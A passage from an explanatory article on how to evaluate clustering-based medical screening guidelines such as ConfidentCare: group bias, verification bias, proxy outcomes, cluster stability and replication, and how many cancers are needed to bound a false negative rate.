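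If an error lowered every woman's score equally, it would do little harm here, because the cluster centres would move too. But an error confined to one patient group pushes those members who are near a cluster boundary in the same direction.

In the run that Alaa and colleagues illustrate, the guideline for the cluster that includes young women with low breast density orders no tests. A woman whose score wrongly places her in that cluster would not get a mammogram. The guideline misses every cancer in the cluster, yet the cluster met the 10% error limit, which is possible only if its records contained practically no cancers.

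Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, measured a similar shift using fixed risk categories instead of clusters. They removed race and ethnicity from the consortium's model for advanced breast cancer (stage II or higher). Among women screened every year, the model then predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that occurred in Black women. The share of Black women in the intermediate and high-risk categories fell from 58.5% to 24.1%. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share in those categories fell from 75.3% to 47.5%, so more than a quarter of them lost a reason to consider extra imaging. The share of Asian women in those categories rose from 3.4% to 10.2%.

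The model's overall AUROC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would have missed this. With race included, the model's predictions matched the observed rates almost perfectly in every group, but that is probably because the researchers tested it on the data they used to build it.

### Tests that few patients had

In the UCLA data, 93.39% of women (about 23,900) had a mammogram score, 9.21% (about 2,360) had an ultrasound score and 2.75% (about 700) had an MRI score. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance as a sampling bias.

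A rule that recommends an MRI depends on data from those 700 women, or about 175 per cluster if they were spread evenly over four clusters. ConfidentCare picks the next test by weighing the information it adds against its cost, and it counts an MRI as seven times as expensive as a mammogram. It therefore needs a good estimate of how much information an MRI adds, but has to base it on a small set of women whom doctors had selected for the scan.

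The numbers are even smaller for a single patient group. A group that made up 5% of the UCLA women would have about 1,280 members. If they had MRIs as often as the other women, about 35 would have had one, and perhaps 3 of those 35 would have had cancer. That is too few to tell whether the MRI rule works for this group.

Patient groups often get scans at different rates. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) lists possible reasons why one ethnic group might have fewer scan results: barriers to care, different practices at its members' local hospitals, or risk tools that use ethnicity as a predictor. Risk tools can create a feedback loop. If a tool underestimates a group's risk, doctors order fewer scans for its members, and the next algorithm has less evidence that scans would help them.

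Missing answers cause a similar problem. When a risk factor is blank, the Gail tool assumes the lowest-risk value, so a gap in a woman's record can only lower her score. At one of the three health systems that McCarthy and colleagues studied, 1.5% of women had a recorded biopsy, compared with 16% and 20% at the other two. The researchers acknowledge that the first system's data were incomplete. In *Threshold-Based Overlap of Breast Cancer High-Risk Classification*, a 2025 study of 180,398 women, biopsy history was missing for every Asian woman under 50.

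For each cluster, and for each patient group within it, the evaluator needs to count the people who had each recommended test and calculate the share with no value recorded for each risk factor. Where almost nobody had a test, the recommendation for it is an extrapolation from other patients.

### Outcomes nobody checked

Usually only people with a suspicious screening result have a biopsy. If a woman has a normal mammogram and never comes back, most datasets count her as healthy. This leads to verification bias, which arises when the chance of having the disease confirmed or ruled out depends on the screening result. It makes the false negative rate look too low, because missed cancers are mostly among the people nobody checked.

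*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example of 500 people:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers if everyone had a biopsy | 67 | 50 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, 5 of them after a normal scan, so the false negative rate appears to be 5 out of 55, or 9%. Begg and Greenes's standard correction assumes that people without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied people with the same scan result. Among people with normal scans, 5 of 40 biopsies found cancer, so the estimate for all 400 is 50 cancers. Among people with abnormal scans, 50 of 75 biopsies found cancer, so the estimate for all 100 is about 67. The corrected false negative rate is 50 out of 117, or 43%.

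Suppose a second group of 500 has the same scan results and the same amount of cancer, but worse access to care. Only 8 of its 400 members with normal scans have a biopsy, and 1 of those 8 has cancer. The apparent false negative rate is 1 out of 51, or just under 2%, which would satisfy the 2% limit that ConfidentCare could not meet at UCLA. The guideline misses the same share of cancers in both groups, but it looks more than four times safer in the group that gets less follow-up.

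The correction gives 43% for the second group too, but only because the 8 biopsies happened to find exactly one cancer. If they had found none, the corrected rate would be 0%, and with two it would be 60%. With these numbers, 8 biopsies would find no cancer about a third of the time, so the correction is inadequate when a study contains few false negatives. The 43% would also be too high if doctors chose to biopsy the people with normal scans who worried them most, because cancer would then be rarer among the rest.

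When a guideline combines several tests, the calculation must be done for each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests. Each added test reduces the number of biopsies behind each estimate.

Better follow-up is safer than a correction. McCarthy and colleagues matched their patients to state cancer registries, which can include cancers diagnosed at other hospitals. Alaa and colleagues do not describe any follow-up of the UCLA women with negative diagnoses.

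Follow-up requirements can also remove one group more than another. Among other exclusions, McCarthy and colleagues removed women with less than five years of follow-up. Together, the exclusions left 73% of the women at one hospital but only 51% at the University of Pennsylvania, where most of the Black women in the study had their mammograms. Penn's later start date probably explains much of the difference.

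### Outcomes that stand in for illness

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a proxy, a substitute for what the designers care about. Alderman and colleagues summarise the best-known case, which Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2019. An algorithm for allocating health care resources used past spending to predict how much care people needed. The health system had historically allocated too little to Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Finding the cause made it possible to reduce the bias by reformulating the algorithm.

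Past diagnoses can mislead in the same way, because a patient gets a diagnosis only if someone looks for the disease. A group that rarely sees a doctor will seem healthy, while a group that is screened often will have more diagnoses, including some for cancers that would never have caused harm, and may seem to be at higher risk than it is.

The choice of outcome, even a careful one, can change which group appears to need more screening. Black and White American women develop invasive breast cancer at nearly the same rate, 127.3 and 131.6 per 100,000 in figures cited by McCarthy and colleagues. But among women screened every year in a 2025 study by Kerlikowske and colleagues, advanced cancer was twice as common in Black women. The researchers use advanced cancer as a stand-in for death from breast cancer, which would take much longer to measure.

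The Gail tool, which predicts any invasive cancer, rated 18% of Black women and 27% of White women as high-risk. The advanced cancer model placed 58.5% of Black women and 14.5% of White women in its intermediate or high categories. The two sets of categories are not equivalent, but the order of the two groups reverses. ConfidentCare's error limit counts all cancers equally, so a cluster's guideline could meet it while missing mainly the most dangerous ones.

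### What a dataset description must state

An outside evaluator can make these checks only if the people who assembled the data describe it properly. Alderman and colleagues set out 29 recommendations, known as STANDING Together, after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen of them concern the description of a dataset. Those that matter most here ask for:

- where and when the data came from, and how the curators selected patients;
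- which groups are present, how the curators defined them, and which expected groups are missing;
- whether patients reported characteristics such as ethnicity themselves, and the share recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say";
- how much data is missing, why, whether this differs between groups, and how the curators filled the gaps;
- differences between groups in which tests people had or how accurate the measurements were;
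- who assigned the outcome labels, how they did it, and whether any label is a proxy;
- changes over time in the population, medical practice or equipment.

These are good practice, not legal requirements. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, report that the UK and Australian medical device regulators have acknowledged them, but that tools for applying them are still lacking and full adoption could be expensive. Following them can also conflict with privacy, because detailed information about a very small group can identify its members. Alderman and colleagues suggest publishing totals instead of individual records for such groups.

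A dataset's curators describe it before the clusters exist, so the designers of a cluster guideline have to add the counts for each cluster themselves. The published summary of the UCLA data consists of four percentages, one for each of the three tests and one for cancer. The records include ethnicity, but the summary does not give the number of Black, Hispanic or Asian women, or how many of them were among the 700 who had an MRI.

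## Testing whether the clusters are stable and reproducible

A cluster's error rate is useful for next year's patients only if the algorithm would form a similar cluster from their records. Cluster stability is how consistently the algorithm groups the same patients together when it runs on altered data. ConfidentCare's procedure checks each split against the error limit but does not test stability, so a split that would disappear in another sample of women can still pass.

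An evaluator can make six checks, roughly in order of effort. The first is to examine how the designers chose the number of clusters. The second and third are to test whether the clusters reappear in resampled data and with other algorithms or starting points. The fourth is to use the finished model to assign new patients to clusters, and the fifth is to repeat the clustering in another population. The last is to test whether a simple rule based on known risk factors does as well as the clusters.

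Researchers often don't test whether their clusters are stable or reproducible. *Challenges of Clustering Multimodal Clinical Data* (Horne, Tibble and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 63 studies that used clustering to look for types of asthma. Only 11 tested stability, and only 4 repeated the analysis in a separate group of patients. Half the studies had 195 patients or fewer.

### How many clusters, if any

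K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, so analysts usually run it with two clusters, then three, and so on, and compare the results. Extra clusters always shrink the distance between patients and their cluster centres, so analysts look for the "elbow", the point after which another cluster shrinks that distance only slightly.

They may also use the silhouette index, which compares a patient's average distance to the other members of her cluster with her average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1. A patient whose average distances are 0.26 and 0.30 scores (0.30 − 0.26) / 0.30, or 0.13, so she would fit almost as well in the other cluster.

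Such measures can disagree with clinical sense, and then someone has to make a judgment. Feng, Izzi-Engbeaya and colleagues (2025), in *Extrahepatic disease clusters and mortality in people with steatotic liver diseases*, clustered 20,183 British men who had fatty liver disease and at least two other long-term conditions. Eight clusters did best on the statistical measures, but the researchers chose five because the eight included two very similar respiratory clusters and two overlapping heart clusters. That seems sensible, but if each cluster had its own guideline, the decision would have left five guidelines instead of eight.

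ConfidentCare makes as many clusters as the error limit allows, so doubling the number of records doubles the number of clusters permitted, even if the women are no more varied.

The data may also contain no clusters at all. Horne and colleagues point out that the silhouette index cannot detect this, because it needs at least two clusters to compare. A few other measures, such as the gap statistic, allow for a single cluster.

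Diabetes research shows why it matters whether clusters are stable and reproducible. In 2018 Ahlqvist and colleagues used Swedish records to divide adult diabetes into five types. One is autoimmune. K-means produced the other four from age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), average blood sugar and two estimates of how the body makes and responds to insulin. Two are severe (insulin-deficient and insulin-resistant) and two are mild (obesity-related and age-related).

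*Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) describes a later simulation by Aoki and colleagues, who generated virtual patients with realistic correlations between these measurements but no subgroups. K-means still returned the same four types. Finding these types in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that they exist. The simulation cannot prove that they don't, because its correlations came from trial patients with long-standing diabetes and heart disease.

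Clusters can be useful even if they are not naturally distinct groups. Age bands also divide a continuum, and women do not change suddenly when they turn 50. But an age band has an explicit limit that stays the same until a panel changes it, while the boundary of a cluster depends on the data used to form it.

### Repeating the clustering on altered data

The basic stability test is to change the dataset slightly, run the algorithm again and see which patients are grouped together. Analysts either take a random subsample, often 80% of the patients, or draw a bootstrap sample, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and compare each result with the original clusters.

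Two measures of cluster stability are common. Suppose the original clustering puts Anna, Beth and Carol in one cluster and Dora, Ella and Fay in another, and a second run puts Carol with Dora, Ella and Fay.

The Jaccard similarity applies to one cluster at a time. It is the number of patients in both versions of the cluster divided by the number in at least one. Anna and Beth are in both versions of the first cluster, and three women are in at least one, so its similarity is 2/3, or 0.67. For the other cluster it is 3/4, or 0.75. With real data, the analyst finds the closest match to each original cluster in every run, counting only the patients in that run's subsample, and then averages each cluster's similarity across runs.

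The adjusted Rand index covers the whole clustering and works with pairs of patients:

ARI = (a − e) / (m − e).

Here a is the number of pairs who are in the same cluster in both runs, e is the number expected by chance, and m is the average number of pairs together per run. Six women make 15 pairs. The first run puts 6 pairs together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together both times. Chance would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. A value of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

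The result looks better without the adjustment because the two runs treat 10 of the 15 pairs (67%) the same way, but much of that agreement is due to chance.

Researchers usually call a cluster stable if its mean Jaccard similarity is at least 0.75. Values between 0.60 and 0.75 suggest a pattern but leave its membership doubtful, and clusters below 0.60 are considered unreliable. For the adjusted Rand index, one common scale puts the start of "moderate" agreement at 0.65. These cut-offs are conventions, not derived from the harm that a wrong assignment does to a patient. If a cluster keeps its size, a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 means that about 14% of its members have been replaced by other patients. This might be acceptable for research on disease types, but it is a lot if each cluster has a different cancer screening schedule.

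Lojo-Rodríguez, Casal-Guisande and colleagues (2026) carefully tested the stability of their clusters in *Characterization of Patients with Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Using Machine Learning Tools*. They clustered 400 patients with advanced lung cancer at one Spanish hospital, using a method related to K-means that also handles categories such as sex. Then they repeated the clustering on 500 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the patients. These patients already had cancer, so the clusters could not guide screening, but designers of a screening guideline could run the same test.

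The mean adjusted Rand index was 0.57. The researchers call this moderate, though it falls short of "moderate" on the scale above. The Jaccard similarities of the five clusters varied widely:

| Cluster | Patients | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients, mostly men, no other illnesses | 127 | 0.70 |
| Heavy smokers, mostly men, in poor general condition | 69 | 0.66 |
| Mostly women, relatively little smoking | 102 | 0.59 |
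| Older patients, mostly men who had smoked | 60 | 0.51 |
| Oldest patients, often with fluid around the lungs | 42 | 0.41 |

None of the five clusters reaches a similarity of 0.75, and three are below 0.60. The smallest cluster had the lowest similarity, 0.41. If it kept its size, this means that about 14 of its roughly 34 patients in a subsample moved to other clusters and about 14 others replaced them.

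The average of 0.57 does not show this because the adjusted Rand index counts pairs of patients, and large clusters contain far more pairs than small ones. Suppose that in a second run the 42 patients in the smallest cluster scattered evenly among the other four clusters, while all the other patients stayed where they were. The smallest cluster would be gone, and its Jaccard similarity would be about 0.1, but the adjusted Rand index for the whole clustering would still be about 0.85. An evaluator therefore needs the Jaccard similarity of every cluster, especially the small ones.

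Small clusters are often, but not always, unstable. *Subtyping of type 2 diabetes from a large Middle Eastern biobank* compares a clustering of all patients with one restricted to patients diagnosed within the past five years. Three clusters kept between 85% and 98% of their members, while the fourth, which had only 28 people, kept 36%.

The lung cancer researchers also tested other numbers of clusters. Six clusters were less stable than five, with a mean index of 0.46 compared with 0.57, but four clusters had the same mean index as five. The test could rule out six clusters but gave no reason to prefer five to four.

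More data make clusters much more stable. When Feng and colleagues re-ran their analysis on 80% of their 36,002 men and women, 98% to 99% of people stayed in the same cluster, and 96% did with half the data. Because each subsample comes from the original dataset, this test measures how much the clusters depend on which of those people were included. It can't show whether the same clusters exist at another hospital.

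### Other algorithms and other starting points

K-means starts from random points, so the standard practice is to run it many times and keep the best result. *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (Dennis, Shields and colleagues, 2019) used 100 runs, and *Machine learning-based reproducible prediction of type 2 diabetes subtypes* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000.

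ConfidentCare's fixed starting point is convenient, but it doesn't show that the clusters are stable. If the woman with the lowest or highest Gail score were missing from the records, the algorithm would start from a different point and might produce different clusters. An evaluator should therefore ask for results from several starting points, even if the final program uses only one.

Comparing algorithms is a harder test. *Identifying Data-Driven Clinical Subgroups for Cervical Cancer Prevention With Machine Learning* used three methods, and all of them found four clusters among women with cervical abnormalities. The paper describes the subgroups as stable across the methods. Agreement on the number of clusters is reassuring only if the methods also put the same women together, and asthma research shows that different methods may not group the same patients together.

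*Features of asthma which provide meaningful insights for understanding the disease heterogeneity* (Deliu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2017) analysed 45 variables for 613 Turkish children with asthma. The researchers clustered the children once on the raw variables and once after condensing the variables into a smaller number of combinations. In both analyses, dividing the children into five clusters made the most clinical sense. But the two sets of clusters had little overlap, even though only the preparation of the variables had changed, and only three of the ten clusters were stable. One analysis produced a mostly female cluster with early, severe asthma, and the other produced a mostly female cluster with early but mild asthma. Most earlier asthma studies had also reported clusters that differed from one another.

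Clinical experts then compared the two results and picked out four features that seemed to matter in both: age when the asthma began, allergy, severity and recent attacks. Clustering on these alone gave five clusters with Jaccard similarities of at least 0.99, including one with only 13 children.

This is an impressive improvement, but part of it probably comes from how simple the data were. Allergy was a yes-or-no variable and most children had mild asthma, so the children fell into a few combinations that almost any run would find again. Stability fell slightly when the researchers used more detailed measures of allergy. They also chose the four features after seeing how these same children had clustered, so the result needs confirming in other children. Even so, a few features that doctors already understand look like a better basis for clusters than everything in the record.

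### Tests that cannot fail

Papers on patient clusters nearly always include a large table comparing the clusters on features such as age, smoking and blood tests, with a column of tiny p-values. If the algorithm used those features to form the clusters, small p-values are expected and are not evidence that the clusters are real.

If K-means divides 1,000 women whose ages are spread evenly from 40 to 74 into two clusters by age, it will split them at about 57. The clusters' average ages will be about 48 and 65, and the difference will be highly significant on a standard test, even though the data don't contain two distinct types of women. The test assumes that the groups were formed without using the women's ages, but K-means formed them to make the ages differ.

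The lung cancer study has such a table. In two of the five clusters, every patient had a score of zero for other illnesses, and the p-value for that feature is below 0.001. This was to be expected because the algorithm had used the score to sort the patients. The table describes the clusters well, but its p-values are not evidence that the clusters are real.

Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem by itself. If an analyst forms the age clusters on half the women and assigns the other half to the nearest cluster centre, the clusters in the second half will differ in age just as much, because those women were assigned by age.

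A valid test uses data that played no part in forming the clusters, ideally outcomes in new patients. Lojo-Rodríguez and colleagues left the tumours' genetic and protein markers out of the clustering so that they could compare the clusters on these markers without circularity. For a screening guideline, the natural outcome is cancer diagnosed after patients join their clusters. ConfidentCare already uses cancer diagnoses to decide whether to keep a split, so cancer rates are a fair test only in patients whose data the algorithm has not used.

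Passing a valid test shows only that the clusters carry some information about the outcome. The two age clusters would pass too, because older women get more breast cancer. In the lung cancer study, median survival ranged from 2 months in one cluster to 18 months in another, although the algorithm did not use survival to form the clusters. But it did use the spread of the cancer and the patients' general condition, both of which doctors already use to predict survival. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown whether the clusters add anything to these measures.

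### Sorting new patients with the frozen model

Before a clinic can use clusters, the developers have to fix everything that determines which cluster a patient is assigned to: the cluster centres, the averages and ranges for rescaling each feature, and the rule for missing values. If a second hospital rescales the features using its own patients' averages, the same patient may be assigned to a different cluster there.

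A frozen model assigns every new patient to a cluster, even one who fits none of them well. The evaluator therefore needs to check whether the clusters in the new data have plausible sizes, whether many patients are far from every cluster centre, and whether outcomes differ between clusters as they did in the original data.

In the cervical study, the researchers formed the four clusters among 9,932 women who already had a diagnosed abnormality, and added the 542,002 women without one as a fifth group. A screening programme has to sort women before it knows who has an abnormality, so the researchers trained a second model to predict a woman's group from her screening record. Its AUROC in the original data was 0.995. The model learned the labels very well, but it could have done so even if they had little medical use.

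They then applied the model to 47,130 women in five other parts of China. The median age of these women was 37 instead of 49, and 11.1% had abnormalities, compared with 1.8% in the original data. Their records did not show whether they had been screened before, so the model could not identify the first cluster, which consisted entirely of women with an earlier screening. The researchers also merged the two highest-risk clusters when estimating risks.

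The order of risk stayed the same. Compared with the healthy group, the odds of at least moderately abnormal cells (CIN2 or worse) were 5.5 times as high in the second cluster and 26.6 times as high in the merged one. But this result supports three groups, while the proposed strategy uses five. The odds ratios also can't be compared with those in the original data, which went up to 4.5, because the researchers used the first cluster as the baseline there.

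Another way to test a frozen model is to compare its assignments with a fresh clustering of the new patients. Dennis and colleagues did this with data from ADOPT, a trial of diabetes drugs. They assigned about 4,000 participants to clusters using the original Swedish cluster centres, then clustered the same people again from scratch. The two sets of clusters looked broadly similar and had the same names, but only 58% of people were in the same cluster both times. If each cluster had its own guideline, 42% of these patients would get a different guideline depending on which set of centres their clinic used.

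Tanabe and colleagues got a better result. They trained a model on patients in Fukushima to predict diabetes type, and tested it on 597 patients in Okinawa whom they had clustered separately. The model's predictions matched the new clustering for 86.3% of patients, so about one in seven was assigned a different type even though both groups were from Japan.

### Starting again in another population

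Researchers who report replicating a set of clusters may have done one of three things. Some sort new patients using the original cluster centres, so the original clusters are bound to reappear. Others rerun the algorithm on the new patients but fix the number of clusters at the original number. The most demanding approach is to estimate the number of clusters from the new data as well.

Mori and colleagues regard only this last approach as a replication of the whole analysis. They cite a review by Varghese and colleagues of 43 attempts to replicate the Swedish diabetes types. Only 18 let the number of clusters vary, and 7 of those found all four non-autoimmune types. The other 11 found different types or only some of the four. Missing data may partly explain this, because 4 of the 18 studies lacked the insulin measures that seem necessary to find the insulin-resistant type.

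Some reviews are less sceptical. The 2025 review *Cluster Analysis in Diabetes Research* emphasises that many studies have found the same main types with largely similar characteristics. *Phenotypic and genetic classification of diabetes* also judges the types broadly reproducible, but notes that their proportions and average measurements vary between ethnic groups. Both views fit the evidence, because sceptics ask whether the algorithm would find four types without being told to, while others ask whether recognisable versions of the types turn up.

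The types look least alike outside the populations in which researchers first described them:

- In South East Asia, the same algorithm and variables produced three types instead of four, according to *Clinical variable-based cluster analysis identifies novel subgroups with a distinct genetic signature*.
- A large Indian study found an additional type, in which people both lacked insulin and resisted its effects.
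- Danquah, Mank and colleagues (2023), in *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes*, studied 541 Ghanaian adults living in Ghana and Europe. With the original variables and the number of clusters set to five, they found the five types, but 73% of people were in the obesity-related one. With variables that suit Ghanaians better, such as waist circumference in place of BMI, they found four clusters, including one linked to malnutrition.

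A type that reappears under the same name may contain different people. In *Characterisation of type 2 diabetes subgroups and their association with ethnicity*, a study of patients in East London, the mild age-related type included 38% of White patients, 76% of Black African Caribbean patients and 84% of South Asian patients. The average age in this type was 72 for White patients and 50 for South Asian patients. A guideline written for the "age-related" type with White patients in mind would also be applied to South Asian patients who were, on average, about two decades younger.

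*Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* found that the severe types recurred across cohorts and clustering methods, whereas the mild types were less stable because they overlap. This makes sense because patients with extreme measurements are easy to recognise. But more than half of the patients in the trial data that Dennis and colleagues analysed had one of the two mild types. The problem may be worse in cancer screening, since most people invited to it are healthy and have unremarkable records.

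### Whether a simple rule does as well

Stable clusters that recur in other populations may still be unnecessary. A rule based on two or three known risk factors, such as age and breast density, is better if it predicts outcomes as well as the clusters do, because a doctor can apply it without software and its cutoffs don't change when new data arrive.

Dennis and colleagues made this comparison for diabetes. In the ADOPT trial, the clusters differed in how many people developed kidney disease, as the Swedish researchers had reported. But the clusters predicted it poorly, with a C-statistic of 0.58 (on the same scale as AUROC). Kidney function at the start of the trial, measured by a routine blood test, had a C-statistic of 0.90. After taking this test into account, the researchers found no evidence that the clusters differed in kidney disease risk. The comparison somewhat favors the blood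 test, because the trial defined kidney disease by a later result on the same test. Age at diagnosis alone predicted how fast blood sugar rose about as well as the clusters did.

The researchers then checked which approach was better for choosing a drug, which is closer to what a guideline does. They built two rules from ADOPT, one that picked the best drug for each cluster and one that used each patient's sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and blood sugar. A second trial, RECORD, had assigned similar drugs at random, so some patients happened to receive the drug that a rule would have chosen. Under the cluster rule, these patients' blood sugar (HbA1c) was 1.8 mmol/mol lower over three years than that of the other patients. Under the simple rule, which used fewer measurements, it was 3.9 mmol/mol lower.

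Clusters lose information because all members of a cluster get the same prediction, while a model based on the measurements can give different predictions for two patients at opposite edges of it. But there is some evidence that cluster membership can still be useful alongside the measurements. *Trajectories of clinical characteristics, complications and treatment choices in data-driven subgroups* followed two groups of patients over several years. Models based on the measurements generally fitted better than models based on cluster membership, but adding membership to the measurements improved the fit for several outcomes, including weight, blood pressure and treatment. However, a better fit doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and the RECORD comparison remains the more relevant test for a guideline.

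The published table suggests that three questions would probably sort most women into the correct cervical cluster: whether they had been screened before, how many types of the human papillomavirus (HPV) they had, and whether their gynaecological examination was normal. Every woman in the first cluster had been screened before, and almost none in the other three had. Women in the third cluster typically had two or three types of HPV, while most women in the other clusters had one. Every woman in the fourth cluster had an abnormal examination, while almost every examination in the second was normal. The researchers compared the risks of their clusters, but comparing the clusters with a short rule like this would show whether the algorithm was needed.

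### Patients near a boundary

Among individual patients, instability matters most for those near the boundary between two clusters. Mori and colleagues give an example of two women who are both 58 at diagnosis and have identical blood sugar and insulin measurements, but one has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5. The algorithm assigns the first woman to the age-related type and the second to the obesity-related type. For a woman 165 cm tall, that difference in BMI is about 1.4 kg, which a person can gain or lose within days.

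A patient can change clusters because her measurements have changed. In one German study, almost a quarter of patients changed diabetes type within five years of diagnosis. Sometimes a change is appropriate, since a woman whose risk has risen should perhaps have a different schedule. But in the cervical study, the second, third and fourth clusters are for women who have never been screened, so a woman in one of them has to leave it after her first screening. She could therefore lose a high priority for further examination just by being screened.

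A change is harder to justify when the patient hasn't changed and the developers have only rerun the algorithm. In the study of two patient groups mentioned above, researchers reclustered people at intervals over eight years, and on average 53% moved to another type as the cluster centres shifted. Some of these people's measurements will also have changed, so the 53% reflects both causes.

Unstable clusters could have serious consequences in cancer screening, where a cluster's guideline may recommend no tests, as one of ConfidentCare's does. If a laboratory added a year of new records and ran the algorithm again, a woman near the edge of a neighbouring cluster could move into the no-test cluster and stop being offered mammograms, and neither she nor her doctor could find out why.

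Neither the Jaccard similarity nor the adjusted Rand index directly measures how often patients' recommendations change. Two clusters may recommend the same test for a particular woman, in which case it doesn't matter which one she joins. Designers could instead rerun the algorithm on resampled data and count how many patients get a different recommendation, separately for each cluster and patient group. A guideline in which 3% of recommendations change is much easier to defend than one in which 30% do, whatever the two indices are. Designers could repeat this count before every update and publish it with the new version.

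Membership probabilities, which estimate how likely a patient is to belong to each cluster, partly address this problem. An international panel on precision medicine in diabetes has recommended that researchers always report the uncertainty of cluster assignments, but Mori and colleagues found that researchers rarely do.

Studies that report how certain each patient's cluster assignment is have found considerable uncertainty. In the UK study of people with liver disease, nearly everyone stayed in the same cluster when Feng and colleagues repeated the analysis on 80% of the data. But many people were close to the boundaries between clusters, and for 29.7% of the men and 22.2% of the women, the probability of belonging to their assigned cluster was under 70%. In a study of 859 German patients with diabetes, the median certainty was 0.13 on a scale from 0 (a complete guess) to 1 (no doubt).

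When Feng and colleagues left out people whose cluster membership was uncertain, the links between clusters and death rates changed little. Conclusions about clusters can therefore be sound even when many individual assignments are doubtful. That may be enough for research, but a screening guideline applies to each person, so it also needs reliable individual assignments.

Tanabe and colleagues labelled patients "undecidable" if no type had a probability of at least 0.6. This applied to 14.2% of the patients in Fukushima. Among the rest, 94% to 100% of patients in three of the four types kept their type over five years, compared with only 69% in the insulin-resistant type.

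A screening programme has to decide whether to invite undecidable patients, even though a research team can set them aside. The designers could give them the single guideline, or the more intensive of the two cluster guidelines that might apply. Either way, these patients form another group with its own missed cancers and false alarms, so their error rates need to be calculated separately.

Probabilities also depend on the model being right about the clusters. For the women whom K-means split at age 57, a model that assumed two clusters could assign a 72-year-old to the older cluster with near certainty, although that cluster does not exist. A high probability means that a patient is a typical member of her cluster, so it is of little use unless the cluster has passed the earlier checks.

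## Measuring error rates in small clusters

A cluster can pass every stability check and still contain too few women with cancer to measure its guideline's false negative rate precisely. Suppose the guideline misses 2 of a cluster's 20 cancers. The observed false negative rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 32%, so the guideline could miss almost no cancers or nearly a third of them. If it missed 20 of 200, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would run from 6% to 15%.

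These are exact intervals, calculated from the probability of each possible number of misses. If the true miss rate were 32%, the upper end of the interval, a guideline would miss 2 or fewer of 20 cancers only 2.5% of the time. At the lower end, it would miss 2 or more only 2.5% of the time.

### Only the women with cancer count

As in the UK cohort, precision depends on the number of cancers, not the number of patients. The interval would run from 1% to 32% whether the 20 women with cancer belonged to a cluster of 240 women or one of 4,000.

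The same problem affects audits that compare groups of patients. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients grouped in 15 ways, such as by insurance status or income. The size of the gap in error rates correlated only moderately (0.56) with how often the gap was statistically significant. Dividing each gap by the smallest one the data could have detected raised the correlation to 0.78. An audit that finds no significant gap can therefore mean that no gap exists or that there were too few cases to detect one.

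Some clusters are too small to show whether a guideline's error rate is unusually high. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how uneven a model's decisions about a group must be for a test to detect bias, and finds that with only a few people even an extreme imbalance may not be enough. The same is true of missed cancers. If a guideline misses a third of cancers overall, as in the UK cohort, it will miss both cancers in a two-cancer cluster one time in nine by chance, so even a 100% false negative rate there would not be significant at the 5% level.

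### How many cancers are enough

A guideline with a true miss rate of 10% has a probability of 0.9ⁿ of catching n cancers in a row. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 29, which is why a 10% limit requires at least 29 cancers.

The smallest number of cancers needed to keep the error rate under a limit η with confidence 1 − δ is log δ / log(1 − η), rounded up. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives this formula for any classifier that has to keep one kind of error under a limit. Users with fewer cases have to accept a higher limit or less confidence. Datasets on rare diseases can easily fall short of the minimum. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) considers one with 31 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, when a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires 59. The paper avoids the minimum by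 assuming that patients' scores follow a bell curve, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

The calculation holds for one guideline that the designers fixed in advance and then applied to new patients. To pass, the guideline must also catch all 29 cancers. A guideline that truly misses 5% of cancers, half the limit, would do so only 23% of the time. It would need a test with about 180 cancers to have an 80% chance of passing. The table shows how many cancers a cluster needs for 95% confidence that the true miss rate is under 10%, and roughly how many women that means at the prevalence in the UCLA data, at the prevalence in the UK cohort, and at 5 per 1,000.

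| Cancers missed | Cancers needed | Women at 8.33% | Women at 1.2% | Women at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 350 | 2,400 | 5,800 |
| 1 | 46 | 550 | 3,800 | 9,200 |
| 2 | 61 | 730 | 5,100 | 12,200 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,240 | 8,600 | 20,600 |
| 11 | 179 | 2,150 | 14,900 | 35,800 |

Small clusters are easier to evaluate in the UCLA records than they would be in routine screening, because cancer is more common in the UCLA records. A cluster of 2,000 women would contain about 167 cancers at the UCLA rate, compared with 10 at a prevalence of 5 per 1,000.

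### The margin in ConfidentCare's guarantee

To keep each cluster's false negative rate under η with confidence 1 − δ, Alaa and colleagues require the observed rate in the training data to be lower than η by a safety margin:

observed rate ≤ η − √[(log|H| + log(4/δ)) / (2m)].

Here |H| is the number of candidate decision trees and m is the number of patients in the cluster. The margin has the form given by Hoeffding's inequality, under which the observed share in n independent yes-or-no observations falls short of the true share by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to δ/(4|H|) and solving for t gives the margin, with n in place of m.

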